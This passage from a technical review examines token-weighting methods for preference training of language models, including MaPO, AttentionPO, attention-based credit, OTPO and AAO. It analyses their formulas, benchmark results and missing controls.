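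Averaging over sites reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. Llama 2 7B has 32 layers, and so 96 sites if one records the residual stream once per layer. The massive values are present in the residual stream at 29 of these sites, from layer 2 to layer 30. The feed-forward steps that create and cancel them contribute opposite outliers that offset each other. With 101 tokens and no contribution from the remaining sites, the affected token's weight is $10 \times 29/96$, or about 3.

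However, the mask can go wrong in this way only if the affected token is in the response, because MaPO standardises over the response alone. GPT-2 has massive activations only at the first token of the sequence, which belongs to the prompt, so the film-review experiment probably avoided this problem. In Llama 2 7B, the first full stop or newline will often be in the prompt too. The risk is greater with short prompts and with the models in the last row of the earlier table, although Sun, Chen and colleagues note that even in Mixtral the affected words mostly come early in a long text.

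This failure is easy to recognise in a printed mask. In one response after another, one or two tokens have weights several times larger than any others, and these tokens are full stops, newlines or function words. The remaining weights are almost equal.

### Size and influence

Even among ordinary tokens, the size of the residual stream says little about its influence, because normalisation removes it. Multiplying a vector by any positive number leaves the output of both LayerNorm and RMSNorm unchanged. What a layer responds to is mainly the direction of the vector, as *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (2026) also stresses. The measurements by Gupta and colleagues show how much normalisation evens out:

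| Model | Average norm | Largest norm | Largest ÷ average | Same ratio after normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 237 | 7,186 | 30 | 1.7 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 78 | 1,374 | 18 | 1.8 |
| GPT-J 6B | 111 | 4,758 | 43 | 1.4 |
| Llama-2-7B | 44 | 3,288 | 74 | 1.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 12 | 549 | 45 | 1.6 |

The figures pool all layers, and norms grow with depth, so some of the difference in length before normalisation is between layers rather than tokens. Still, normalisation reduces a token's vector from 74 times the average length to no more than about 1.5 times the average before the next step.

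Each layer adds its output to the residual stream before the next normalisation, so the same output changes the direction of a short residual vector more than that of a long one. The ratio of an attention or feed-forward output's length to the residual stream's length is therefore a better guide to the output's influence than either length alone. MaPO loses this ratio because it standardises each site separately.

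A more direct way to measure a value's influence is to remove it and see how the predictions change. Owen and colleagues did this for massive activations in a wide range of models, measuring perplexity (how poorly a model predicts a text) on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Setting the activations to zero raised perplexity from 7.26 to 18,441 in Llama-3.2-3B, but only from 6.08 to 6.23 in Phi-4 and from 30.42 to 30.57 in GPT-2. They found no clear way to tell in advance which models would be badly affected. The size of these activations alone therefore cannot measure their effect.

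Sun, Canziani and colleagues found further support for this conclusion by training versions of a 7-billion-parameter Llama-style model from scratch. The standard version had a largest activation of 3,818 and a perplexity of 10.1. Turning off weight decay, which pulls parameters towards zero during training, raised the largest activation to 12,275 and the perplexity to 10.4. A different arrangement of the normalisation steps lowered the largest activation to 92, with a perplexity of 10.0. Models of almost equal quality can therefore differ more than a hundredfold in their largest activations because of design choices unrelated to any token's meaning.

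The relation between size and influence can even be negative. In attention, every earlier position has a key, a vector that the model compares with a query from the current position to set the attention weight. *A Simple and Effective $L_2$ Norm-Based Strategy for KV Cache Compression* (Devoto et al., 2024) finds that keys with low norms often receive the most attention, so its method saves memory by discarding the keys with the highest norms. *HashEvict* (2024) reports the same correlation. In the residual stream, however, tokens with massive values attract attention, and researchers call them attention sinks because they do so regardless of their meaning. A token that attracts attention can therefore have large activations at one site and small ones at another.

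Key norms are not a dependable signal either. *TriAttention* (2026), a newer method for the same purpose, estimates a key's importance mainly from its distance to later queries. It uses the norm only to supplement this estimate, with a higher norm raising the importance score.

It is hard to tell from the weights alone whether a token with large activations also has a large influence on the output, but the values before standardising can help. If the same full stop or newline has almost the same large value in every response, the mask is weighting a constant. Measuring what an ordinary token contributes requires changing its activations and seeing how the output changes.

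### No information about the preference

A token can have a large effect on the model's predictions and still be irrelevant to the preference. In a sentence about a film, the word "film" helps the model predict much of what follows, but a reader who prefers positive reviews doesn't care about it. MaPO can't distinguish such tokens from those that matter to the preference, because its formula uses neither the preference label nor the other response.

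Suppose a rejected response reads "Great question! The flight takes about five hours," when the flight takes two. In a dataset that teaches accuracy, the chosen response might be the same response with "two" instead of "five", so the preference depends on that word. In a dataset that teaches brevity, the chosen response might be "About five hours," so the preference depends on the superfluous words. MaPO gives the rejected response the same weights in both datasets. A mask that concentrates on "five" would suit the first dataset but mostly miss the superfluous words that matter in the second.

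No method could infer the reason for a preference from one label. The reason becomes visible over many pairs, for example when accurate answers or short ones keep winning. DPO weights all tokens equally, so it can learn the reason from any of them. A method with a learned mask can learn it in both the policy and the token weights. In MaPO, only the policy can learn it, from a signal that the mask has already filtered.

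The best mask seems to vary with the task. Christopoulou and colleagues found that their learned masks worked best with 20% to 40% of the weights at zero for summaries and programs, and with 60% to 80% at zero for helpful dialogue. They used a different model for each task, so the choice of model could also explain the difference. Still, one fixed list of weights is unlikely to suit all of these tasks.

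A weighting rule that ignores the preference label can still be useful, because some tokens matter little to almost any preference and a fixed rule can leave them out. DPO's equal coefficients also ignore the label, apart from their sign, and so does the frequency mask of Saini and colleagues. Leaving out these tokens is less ambitious than finding the ones on which a particular preference depends, and a developer can do it by counting words, without reading any activations.

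One can see this failure by printing the mask for the same response in two datasets that teach different things, because the weights will be identical. If the tokens with the highest weights don't make sense for either purpose, the mask is measuring something other than relevance to what the datasets teach.

### A frozen mask and a changing policy

MaPO's weights come from the reference model and stay fixed, so they may suit the policy less as training changes it. Suppose "dull" has a weight of 0.90 in a rejected review, $\beta$ is 0.1, and the policy has already cut the word's probability to 5% of the reference model's, a log-ratio of about -3. This token adds $0.1 \times 0.9 \times 3 = 0.27$ to the margin. If the rest of the pair adds nothing, the factor $\sigma(-M)$ that scales the whole gradient falls from 0.50 to 0.43. "Dull" still receives the largest push in the response, although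 the policy has little left to learn about it, and the smaller factor weakens the push on every other token.

How quickly this happens is uncertain. The closest evidence in the *SparsePO* experiments is the changing share of zeros in the learned masks. For film reviews, the log-ratio mask lost many of its zeros during training, so the weights that suited the start of training were not the ones it settled on. For programs, Christopoulou and colleagues report that the shares stayed within about 4 to 6 percentage points. However, the changes came from the small added layers, which start out untrained, so they may reflect these layers learning their task rather than older weights becoming invalid.

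Massive activations seem to change much less. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them at the same kinds of token in Llama 2 7B and in its chat version, which was further trained on instructions and human preferences. If this holds generally, some of the least informative parts of an activation mask are among those that stay valid longest.

The weights alone don't show whether the mask is stale, but printing them with the current log-ratios can. Large weights on tokens whose log-ratios have already moved far, alongside small weights on tokens whose log-ratios have barely moved, suggest that the mask is no longer useful. Applying the same formula to the policy's own activations at a later checkpoint would show how much the two masks differ, but not which is better.

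### Why a trained readout has a better case

The best argument for using activations is that they contain a great deal of information about each token. In symbols, the sparse autoencoders that inspired MaPO approximate an activation vector as

$$a \approx b + \sum_j f_j\, d_j.$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_j$ is one of the learned directions and $f_j$ is how strongly that direction is present. *Constrain Alignment with Sparse Autoencoders* (Yin, Leong and colleagues, 2025) uses such directions in preference training to constrain how the model changes. The method is designed to make training simpler and more stable.

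But the same formula shows why an average makes poor use of that information. Taking the mean of the entries on both sides gives

$$\mu(a) \approx \mu(b) + \sum_j f_j\, \mu(d_j).$$

Each feature counts in the average in proportion to the mean of its direction's entries, which is unrelated to what the feature represents. Suppose that in a four-dimensional model negative sentiment has the direction (1, -1, 1, -1) and the start of a sentence has the direction (1, 1, 1, 1). The average then includes the start of a sentence at full strength but omits sentiment, because the entries of its direction sum to zero. A norm would reflect both features but wouldn't show which one was present.

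A trained readout replaces the average with a weighted sum $w \cdot a$, in which feature $j$ counts in proportion to $w \cdot d_j$. With $w$ equal to (1, -1, 1, -1), the readout in the example responds to sentiment and ignores the start of a sentence. Training can find such a $w$ if it helps fit the preference data. The readout can also learn to ignore dimensions with massive activations, and a readout trained for brevity can differ from one trained for accuracy. The learned mask in *SparsePO* is a readout of this kind, with one weighted sum per layer followed by a ReLU. The richness of activations therefore supports using the learned mask much more than it supports using MaPO.

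A readout can also learn a wrong direction. Christopoulou and colleagues first tried separate readouts for chosen and rejected responses, but gave them up because the model overfitted. A readout trained on the preference loss can also widen the margin just by changing the token weights. A developer could avoid this by first fitting the readout to tokens that people have marked as relevant, then freezing it. The token weights would be fixed and open to inspection before training, like MaPO's, but people would have to mark the tokens.

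## Using attention from a comparison prompt

AttentionPO prompts the frozen reference model to choose the better of two responses, then gives more weight to the tokens the model attends to when it answers. In MaPO, the reference model reads each response without judging it, so the weights can't reflect what a preference is about. Huang and colleagues, who developed AttentionPO, hypothesise that the tokens it emphasises matter most to the quality of a response. The method improved most chat results, but it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the choice of tokens.

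### From a verdict to token weights

AttentionPO computes the weights for a preference pair in six steps:

1. Insert the prompt and both responses into a judging prompt that asks for the better response and allows only "A" or "B" as the answer. The preference label stays hidden.
2. Run the reference model once. In its last layer, read the attention from this one-token verdict to every token of both responses, and average it over the attention heads.
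3. Swap the two responses and repeat, because a judge may favour a position.
4. Average the two readings for each token.
5. Divide by the total within each response, so that its weights sum to 1. (The verdict also attends to the instructions and the question, so the readings do not sum to 1 on their own.)
6. In responses of at least five tokens, set the first token's weight to an equal share and rescale the others so that the total is again 1.

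The table applies these steps to "The film was dull ." using invented readings. The last column shows each weight multiplied by the number of tokens, as in the loss.

| Token | First pass | Second pass | Average | Normalised | First token corrected | Times length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.020 | 0.016 | 0.018 | 0.450 | 0.200 | 1.00 |
| film | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.109 | 0.55 |
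| was | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.025 | 0.036 | 0.18 |
| dull | 0.012 | 0.018 | 0.015 | 0.375 | 0.545 | 2.73 |
| . | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.075 | 0.109 | 0.55 |

Attention is never negative, so AttentionPO never reverses the training signal on a token as MaPO's printed formula does. The judging prompt surrounds a response with different text than the training data does, which can change how the first and last few characters split into tokens. Huang and colleagues match the two versions by edit distance and give unmatched tokens a weight of 0. Usually over 95% of tokens have a match. If the marker that ends a response has no match, training has no direct effect on where the model stops.

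### The loss and response length

With $a_t$ for the corrected weight and $|y|$ for the number of tokens, the loss is

$$L = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\,|y^c|\sum_t a_t\,\rho_t(y^c) - \beta\,|y^r|\sum_t a_t\,\rho_t(y^r)\Big).$$

The loss has no KL terms. The factor $|y|$ makes the average coefficient $\beta$, as in DPO. Equal weights of $1/|y|$ would give exactly the DPO loss.

The factor also preserves DPO's dependence on length, since a longer response has more total weight. *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization* (2025) traces DPO's length bias to the difference in total weight between the chosen and rejected responses. The chosen response has the larger total in most pairs because chosen responses tend to be longer. In the two datasets that Huang and colleagues used, chosen responses were on average 34 tokens longer than rejected ones in one and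 9 tokens shorter in the other.

### Weights that depend on the other response

The derivation starts from a reward $r(x,y)$ that belongs to one response and a penalty that weights that response's tokens. Its solution for the reward is

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,|y|\sum_t a_t\,\rho_t(y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

As in DPO, $Z(x)$ should cancel when one reward is subtracted from the other. But $Z(x)$ sums over all possible responses, and each term contains that response's weights. In AttentionPO these weights also depend on $y'$, the other response in the prompt. The verdict comes after both responses, so its attention to one depends on the content of the other, and dividing by the total within each response does not remove this dependence.

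The constant is therefore really $Z(x,y')$. The chosen response has the rejected one as its partner and vice versa, so the subtraction leaves

$$\beta\log Z(x,y^r) - \beta\log Z(x,y^c),$$

which is generally not zero. The loss omits this term. It would vanish if each response had the same weights whatever its partner.

The weighted sum depends on which other response is in the comparison, so it is not a reward for a single response either. Suppose responses P, Q and R each have two tokens, with log-ratios of 1 and -1. Scaled weights of 1.5 and 0.5 give a response a sum of 1, while 0.5 and 1.5 give it -1. If the judge puts more attention on P's first token and Q's second when comparing P with Q, P wins with a margin of 0.2 at a $\beta$ of 0.1, a predicted probability of 55%. The same pattern can make Q beat R and R beat P. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that each response has one fixed reward,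 and no set of fixed rewards can produce this cycle.

The method is attractive mainly because the token weights for one answer depend on the other answer. In a wrong answer about a flight, the words that matter depend on whether the alternative is more accurate or just shorter, and a judge model given both answers can attend to different words in each case. The loss is still a usable training objective when the token weights are fixed, but the derivation from a weighted penalty doesn't justify it.

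The error bound that Huang and colleagues prove concerns a different gap, the one between their formula and the true optimum of the weighted objective. Let $\delta$ be the largest amount by which a scaled weight differs from 1, $C$ the largest log-ratio in either direction, and $L$ the average response length, which for simplicity is the same under all the policies. They first show that the KL divergence from each of the two policies to DPO's optimum is at most $2\delta CL$. They then convert both results to total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give to any set of responses, and add them:

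$$\text{distance} \le 2\sqrt{\delta\, C\, L}.$$

For weights as uneven as the paper's, the bound on total variation distance exceeds 1, the largest value that distance can take, unless the log-ratios are tiny. The bound also compares both policies with DPO's, so it can be small only when token weighting hardly changes the optimum. The proof assumes that a response's weights depend only on that response, so it doesn't cover weights that also depend on the response it is paired with.

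### Results on two Llama models

The main experiments start from two versions of Llama-3-8B. The SFT version had only supervised fine-tuning on conversations. Its preference pairs came from various models, and GPT-4 graded them. The Instruct version is Meta's finished chat model. For each of its pairs, a small ranking model chose the best and worst of five of its own responses. Each dataset has about 60,000 pairs.

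AlpacaEval measures how often a judge prefers the model's answer to one from GPT-4, either raw or after a statistical correction for length. MT-Bench gives a score from 1 to 10, and Arena-Hard also compares the model's answers with GPT-4's, on harder questions. GPT-4o-mini judged all three.

| Starting model | Method | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
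| SFT | none | 4.63 | 9.20 | 5.47 | 9.92 |
| SFT | DPO | 17.70 | 22.88 | 6.54 | 38.54 |
| SFT | SimPO | 29.11 | 32.26 | 6.13 | 47.01 |
| SFT | AttentionPO | 20.23 | 21.55 | 6.52 | 49.72 |
| Instruct | none | 32.60 | 33.60 | 6.78 | 37.57 |
| Instruct | DPO | 44.72 | 49.02 | 6.73 | 53.98 |
| Instruct | SimPO | 47.73 | 56.79 | 6.51 | 54.94 |
| Instruct | AttentionPO | 58.29 | 60.77 | 7.19 | 52.06 |

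On the Instruct model, AttentionPO had the best AlpacaEval and MT-Bench results of the 13 training methods compared. On Arena-Hard, it scored below DPO and four other methods. Across three rounds of evaluation, AttentionPO scored 52.30 and DPO scored 55.32, with 95% intervals of 0.70 and 1.58 respectively, so the gap is probably not due to variation in judging. The rounds reused the same trained models, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs.

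The pattern reversed on the SFT model. AttentionPO came first on Arena-Hard, 11 points ahead of DPO, but slightly behind DPO on MT-Bench and length-controlled AlpacaEval, and far behind SimPO on both AlpacaEval measures. Length may explain part of the Arena-Hard lead, since AttentionPO's answers there averaged 1,157 tokens, compared with 921 for DPO, and its AlpacaEval lead over DPO disappeared after correcting for length. Huang and colleagues rule out verbosity because AttentionPO's answers were no longer than those of the starting model and some baselines, but the relevant comparison is with DPO. On the Instruct model, the two methods produced answers of similar length, so verbosity is an unlikely explanation for the large AlpacaEval gain.

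A third model, based on Mistral-7B, also gave mixed results. AttentionPO beat DPO on raw AlpacaEval (19.47 vs. 14.62) and Arena-Hard (13.88 vs. 12.45) but scored lower on MT-Bench (5.36 vs. 5.85).

Some of the difference in results between AttentionPO and DPO may come from the training settings. Huang and colleagues trained AttentionPO themselves, tried four values of $\beta$ and kept the best checkpoint on validation data. For DPO, SimPO and most other baselines, they used models that SimPO's developers had already trained and tuned. Running their own code with equal weights would have given a matched DPO run, but the paper and its appendices don't report one.

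There is no random-weight control either. This gap matters because a mask of random numbers came within a point of the learned mask in one *SparsePO* experiment. Training with random or shuffled attention weights would show whether the benefit comes from emphasizing these particular tokens or just from concentrating the weight on a few tokens.

### Other sources of weights

Several variants on the Instruct model come closer to isolating the effect of the weights:

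| Variant | AlpacaEval, raw | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttentionPO | 58.29 | 60.77 | 7.19 | 52.06 |
| Attention from the SFT model | 44.67 | 48.54 | 6.99 | 45.71 |
| Attention rollout | 54.87 | 54.84 | 6.71 | 48.23 |
| Spoken scores | 57.76 | 57.95 | 6.89 | 61.41 |
| First token uncorrected | 57.27 | 61.14 | 6.93 | 51.64 |
| No length factor | 55.69 | 62.00 | 6.79 | 44.59 |

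The most informative variant trains the Instruct model using attention from the weaker SFT model. The AlpacaEval advantage over DPO disappeared, and the Arena-Hard score fell to 8 points below DPO's. In the opposite direction, attention from the Instruct model raised the SFT model's Arena-Hard score from 49.72 to 58.21 and its raw AlpacaEval win rate from 20.23 to 27.74. The source of the weights therefore matters, and the training settings alone can't explain the AlpacaEval gains. But these results don't compare either set of weights with equal weights under the same settings.

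Huang and colleagues also tried attention from layers 1, 8, 16, 24 and 32. The first and last layers did better than the middle ones, and the last did best. Attention rollout, which combines all layers to estimate how much the final output draws on each input token, did worse, perhaps because it includes the middle layers. The best layer may depend on the purpose. *How Does Reasoning Flow?* (2026) uses attention from the middle third of the layers to find the tokens through which information reaches the final answer of a mathematical solution. It then gives those tokens more credit in reinforcement learning.

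For the spoken scores, the model splits a response into short parts and rates each from 1 (filler) to 5 (critical content). It often failed to reproduce the response accurately, which left only 10,111 of the 59,876 training pairs usable. Huang and colleagues trained on these for five epochs instead of one. This variant was slightly worse than the attention variant on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench but 9 points better on Arena-Hard. Its rating prompt contains only the question and one response, so the weights don't depend on the other response in the pair and the problem with $Z(x,y')$ does not arise. The two variants differ in too many ways to show whether the comparison helps, but the result suggests that good weights don't require a comparison.

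Removing the factor $|y|$ from the loss requires a larger $\beta$. Huang and colleagues raised it from 0.005 to 2, which is close to 0.005 times the average response length of about 360 tokens. This kept the overall training strength similar. The length-controlled win rate rose slightly, while the other three scores fell. Huang and colleagues suggest that without the factor, the model learns to maximise the average reward per token instead of the total.

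### Which tokens get the weight

The final weights are highly concentrated. A rough calculation from their average spread suggests that, for the chosen responses in the SFT data, they are as concentrated as if about 11 of the 269 tokens shared all the weight equally. For the Instruct model, the equivalent is about 17 of 357 tokens.

Huang and colleagues list the tokens with the highest average weights, among those that occur at least 100 times. For the SFT model, "True" has the highest average weight in chosen responses, at 0.124, and most of the other listed tokens are also judgement words, such as "Neutral", "False" and "No". The Instruct model's list includes "(Note", "Yes" and the beginnings of negations such as "doesn't" and "wouldn't". These words could well decide a comparison, since "True", for example, is practically the whole answer to a true-or-false question.

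However, the ranking favours words that occur in short answers. The weights in a response sum to 1, so a one-word answer gets a weight of 1 however little the verdict attends to it. If "True" is the entire answer in 10 of 100 occurrences and has a weight of 0.004 in the other 90, its average is about 0.10. The fragment "Ye" in the list for rejected responses is an even clearer case. Its average weight is 0.82, which is hardly possible unless it makes up most of the answer. Multiplying each weight by the response's length before averaging would remove this bias, because the only token of a one-word answer would then have the same weight as an average token in a longer answer.

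### Attention sinks inside a response

The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026) gives the first token of a sequence as the standard example of an attention sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that attending to this token prevents a model from mixing information between tokens too much. An attention head has to distribute all of its attention, and the sink takes the share that would otherwise mix in unneeded content.

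Attention peaks at the first token of a response in both the Instruct and SFT models. Before correction, that token receives 8.25% of the response's attention in the Instruct model and 12.55% in the SFT model, both about 30 times what it would receive if attention were spread equally across the response. Huang and colleagues describe the first token as an attention sink and note that responses usually open with phrases of little importance.

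But this token is not the first in the sequence. Instructions and a question precede it in the judging prompt, and the usual sink at the start of that prompt drops out when AttentionPO normalises within the response. Sinks can also form later. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (Wong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that uninformative tokens at any position in a text can turn into sinks in the middle layers. This happened in several families of Qwen models but not in Llama 3.1, which is closely related to the models here. The response's first token may instead attract attention because it marks where the response begins, which would be useful to a judge.

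Other sinks may remain after the correction. *Unveiling and Harnessing Hidden Attention Sinks* (2024) reports that full stops, colons and newlines often receive high attention well after the start of a text. Punctuation is rare in the lists of heavily weighted tokens, though an exclamation mark followed by two newlines appears in one. Those lists are biased towards short answers, so they are weak evidence that AttentionPO avoids such sinks in long ones.

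The correction makes less difference than Huang and colleagues suggest. In their table, restoring the sink raises the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate from 60.77 to 61.14, although they write that it reduces performance on all benchmarks. That rise and the fall on Arena-Hard, from 52.06 to 51.64, are within the uncertainty of repeated evaluations. The clearest losses are in the raw win rate, which falls by 1 point, and the MT-Bench score, which falls from 7.19 to 6.93.

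### Attention from a reward model

AttentionPO adapts an earlier idea from reinforcement learning. A reward model normally scores a whole response, and the policy receives the score only after the last token. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) introduces Attention Based Credit (ABC), which distributes the score over the tokens in proportion to the attention each receives in the reward model's last layer when it computes the score. For example, if the score is 6 and three tokens receive 50%, 30% and 20% of the attention, their rewards are 3, 1.8 and 1.2.

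The total is still 6, so ABC changes when the policy receives reward but not how much it receives. Chan and colleagues prove that a policy optimal for their reward is also optimal for the original, provided that part of the score is still given at the end. AttentionPO has no such guarantee, because its weights change the sums that the loss compares.

Their experiments include the control that AttentionPO lacks, a version that spreads the score evenly. The table gives the average reward during training with 95% confidence intervals:

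| Task | Score at the end | Spread evenly | ABC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 7.21 ± 0.39 | 6.60 ± 0.19 | 8.32 ± 0.16 |
| Summaries | 9.03 ± 0.13 | 9.03 ± 0.15 | 9.18 ± 0.17 |
| Dialogue | 5.78 ± 0.14 | 6.44 ± 0.06 | 6.55 ± 0.04 |

In dialogue, the even spread achieved 0.66 of ABC's 0.77-point gain, so most of the benefit came from rewarding tokens earlier rather than from attention. In film reviews, attention made a real difference. A separate judge preferred ABC's dialogue responses to those from ordinary training 69% of the time, but Chan and colleagues don't report that comparison for the even spread.

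They also tried the policy's own attention as it wrote film reviews, which worked only slightly better than an even spread and about as well as ordinary training. The reward model's attention was more useful, which supports Huang and colleagues' decision to have the reference model judge the responses before reading its attention.

Attention has no sign, so it can't distinguish a passage that improves a response from one that makes it worse. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that ABC treats both alike. *AttnSR* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, handles this by using attention only to set the size of each step's credit, while the task's outcome sets its sign. In AttentionPO, the preference label sets the direction for the whole response. If attention from the verdict falls on the one good paragraph of a rejected answer, training lowers that paragraph's probability more than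 DPO would. AttentionPO also uses the attention even when the verdict disagrees with the label.

A reward model's attention can also be on the wrong tokens. In an example from *SCAR* (2025), ABC gives much of the credit to the final full stop and almost none to crucial earlier words. SCAR instead estimates how much each part of a response adds to the reward, which can be negative. SCAR's responses won 54.9% of comparisons with ABC's.

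### Does attention explain a decision?

Researchers have disagreed since 2019 about whether attention shows why a model made a prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention was often uncorrelated with gradient-based measures of importance, and that very different attention patterns could lead to the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that the answer depends on what counts as an explanation. They proposed four tests, one of which replaces the attention with uniform weights, and found that the alternative patterns did poorly on a simple diagnostic. Their tests used recurrent networks, an older design than the transformer.

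*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone should use attention to measure the importance of each input token when other methods, such as computing gradients or removing tokens to see what changes, exist for exactly that purpose. One practical reason is that AttentionPO needs two forward passes per pair, while removing tokens one by one would need hundreds.

In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) tested how well attention predicts the effects of removing parts of the input. A plain average over heads was quite inaccurate for one model, Phi-3.5-mini. They then learned a coefficient for each head from 2,000 examples with 32 random removals each. The weighted average predicted the effects about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every new text. These results call into question plain averages like the one AttentionPO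 takes over the heads of one layer. AttentionPO's developers could learn head coefficients from removals that change the verdict. They mention choosing particular heads as future work, but expect the best choice to differ between models.

Huang and colleagues say that they do not assume attention is interpretable, and a weighting method can work without explaining anything. But their hypothesis that tokens with more attention are more important needs some link between attention and the reference model's verdict, and between that verdict and the annotators' preference. Even a perfect account of why the model chose "A" would identify the wrong tokens if the annotators chose "A" for another reason.

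Gradients offer a more direct way to read a judge. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Grad2Reward*, use a frozen copy of the starting model to decide whether a response meets a criterion. They compute the gradient of the verdict's log-probability with respect to each token's input vector $e_t$ and multiply the two:

$$b_t = e_t \cdot \nabla_{e_t}\log p(\text{verdict}).$$

This method estimates how much each token supports or opposes the verdict. A softmax turns these estimates into shares of the reward, so tokens that oppose the verdict get small shares. The method requires a backward pass through the judge, which takes more compute than reading its attention.

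Zhang and colleagues also tried the size of the gradient alone, which, like attention, has no sign. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the signed version beat ordinary reinforcement learning on all four sets of medical and scientific questions, scoring 44.5 against 39.5 on HealthBench. The two unsigned versions beat ordinary reinforcement learning on two sets and lost on the other two, including HealthBench, where they scored 38.7 and 38.0. (The paper's ablation table makes the unsigned versions look better because its row for ordinary training repeats the untrained model's scores.) The researchers did not test attention itself, but the results suggest that a judge's internal signals are more useful when they show the direction of a token's influence on the verdict as well as its strength.

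## Token weights that use the other response or the preference label

MaPO computes its weights from one response at a time, without the preference label. AttentionPO also uses the other response, through a judging prompt. Other methods match the tokens of the two responses, and some also use the label to compare gradients or train the weights. Most of these methods need more computation than MaPO, which only averages activations that the reference model already computes during training.

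### Raising the tokens that both responses share

Two answers to the same question often agree on the part that answers it and differ in the surrounding details. OTPO, the method in *Optimal Transport-Based Token Weighting scheme for Enhanced Preference Optimization*, therefore gives more weight to tokens that have a close match in the other response.

It compares the models' last-layer vectors. Let $M_{ij}$ be the distance between the vector at token $i$ of the chosen response and the vector at token $j$ of the rejected one. Optimal transport treats weight as a quantity to move from one response to the other, at a cost equal to the distance. The plan $\Gamma_{ij}$ sets how much weight links each pair of tokens, and OTPO looks for the plan that minimises

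$$\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}M_{ij} + \epsilon_1\sum_{i,j}\Gamma_{ij}\log\Gamma_{ij} + \epsilon_2\big[\text{KL}(r, \mathbf{1}) + \text{KL}(c, \mathbf{1})\big],$$

where $r$ and $c$ are the row and column sums of $\Gamma$. The first term favours links between similar tokens, and the second spreads the weight over more links. The third keeps each token's total near 1, its weight in DPO. Setting the derivative to zero gives, up to a constant factor,

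$$\Gamma_{ij} \propto e^{-M_{ij}/\epsilon_1}\,(r_i c_j)^{-\epsilon_2/\epsilon_1},$$

so the link between two tokens weakens exponentially with their distance. A token's weight is its row or column sum. OTPO rescales the weights so that each response's total equals the number of tokens in the shorter response.

Suppose a flight takes two hours, the chosen answer is "About two hours" and the rejected answer is "Five hours". Let the distance be 0.5 between the two occurrences of "hours", 1 between "two" and "Five", and 3 for all other pairs. With $\epsilon_1 = 1$ and $\epsilon_2 = 0.2$, the values used for most of the experiments on one of the datasets, the rescaled plan is:

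| | Five | hours | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| About | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| two | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.74 |
| hours | 0.08 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| Weight | 0.85 | 1.15 | 2.00 |

The preference depends on the numbers, but "hours" gets the largest weight in both responses. OTPO's weights depend on the other response but not on the label, because swapping the labels would only swap the rows and columns.

Raising the weights of shared tokens is also wasteful when both responses open with the same words, because those words largely cancel in the loss but still take up part of a fixed total weight.

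Real weights vary less than those in the invented example. In the paper's illustration, the chosen response begins "The capital of France is Paris," and the answer itself, "Paris", gets a weight of 1.24, which is lower than the weights of "The" (1.48) and the comma after "Paris" (1.28).

The paper does not specify whether the vectors come from the policy or the reference model. If they come from the frozen reference model, developers could compute the weights in advance, as with MaPO. If they come from the policy, the weights would change during training, and the gradient could flow through them unless the code blocked it. The paper's gradient formula treats the weights as constants, which is consistent with using either the reference model or the policy with the gradient through the weights blocked.

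### How much the matching contributes

OTPO changes two things at once. It redistributes weight within each response, and it gives both responses the same total. An ablation on Llama-3-8B-Instruct separates the two effects, using AlpacaEval win rates:

| Weights | Length-controlled | Raw |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 48.14 | 51.52 |
| Equal within each response, same total for both | 52.60 | 46.36 |
| OTPO | 53.37 | 47.58 |
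| OTPO's matching, but totals equal to response length | 48.51 | 52.12 |

Equalising the totals accounts for 4.46 of the 5.23 points that OTPO gains after length correction. The matching adds 0.77 points with equal totals and 0.37 without them. A simpler method that compares each token with the average vector of the other response reached 53.28, so the transport calculation itself made almost no difference.

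The matching may contribute more on other data. On a second dataset, HelpSteer2, OTPO scored 29.64, DPO 27.91 and SamPO 26.95. SamPO equalises the totals by dropping random tokens from the longer response. The equal-weight control is missing for that dataset.

Huang and colleagues also trained their two Llama models with OTPO. It beat DPO by 1.4 and 2.2 points on length-controlled AlpacaEval, but its raw win rates were lower than DPO's, by 3.3 points on the SFT model and by less than 0.1 points on the Instruct model. One would expect this pattern from a method that mainly changes the effect of length.

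The OTPO paper also checks its weights against a reward model. It replaces one token at a time with a filler token and records how much the reward falls. These falls had a correlation of 0.76 with the OTPO weights, and the paper uses the answer about Paris as an example. But a token can be essential to a response's score without explaining why that response was preferred to another. Removing "Paris" would make either answer worse, so the test favours content that both answers share.

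### Lowering the tokens that both responses share

By contrast, the AAO method in *Ambiguity Awareness Optimization* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2025) gives less weight to words that occur in similar contexts in both responses. The upward and downward gradients for these words nearly cancel, and Li and colleagues argue that this conflict makes training less effective.

AAO compares input embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before its first layer. For every token, it computes the cosine similarity with each token of the other response, rescales the similarities to between 0 and 1, and keeps the largest, $S$. Two thresholds, $a > b$, then determine the weight:

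$$w = \begin{cases}(1-S)^2 & \text{if } S > a\\ 1 & \text{if } b < S < a\\ 1+S & \text{if } S < b.\end{cases}$$

The printed formula for $S$ contains an error. It rescales each token's similarities by that token's own minimum and maximum and then takes the largest, which is always 1, so every weight would be 0. The text instead describes rescaling over all similarities between the two responses, which avoids the problem.

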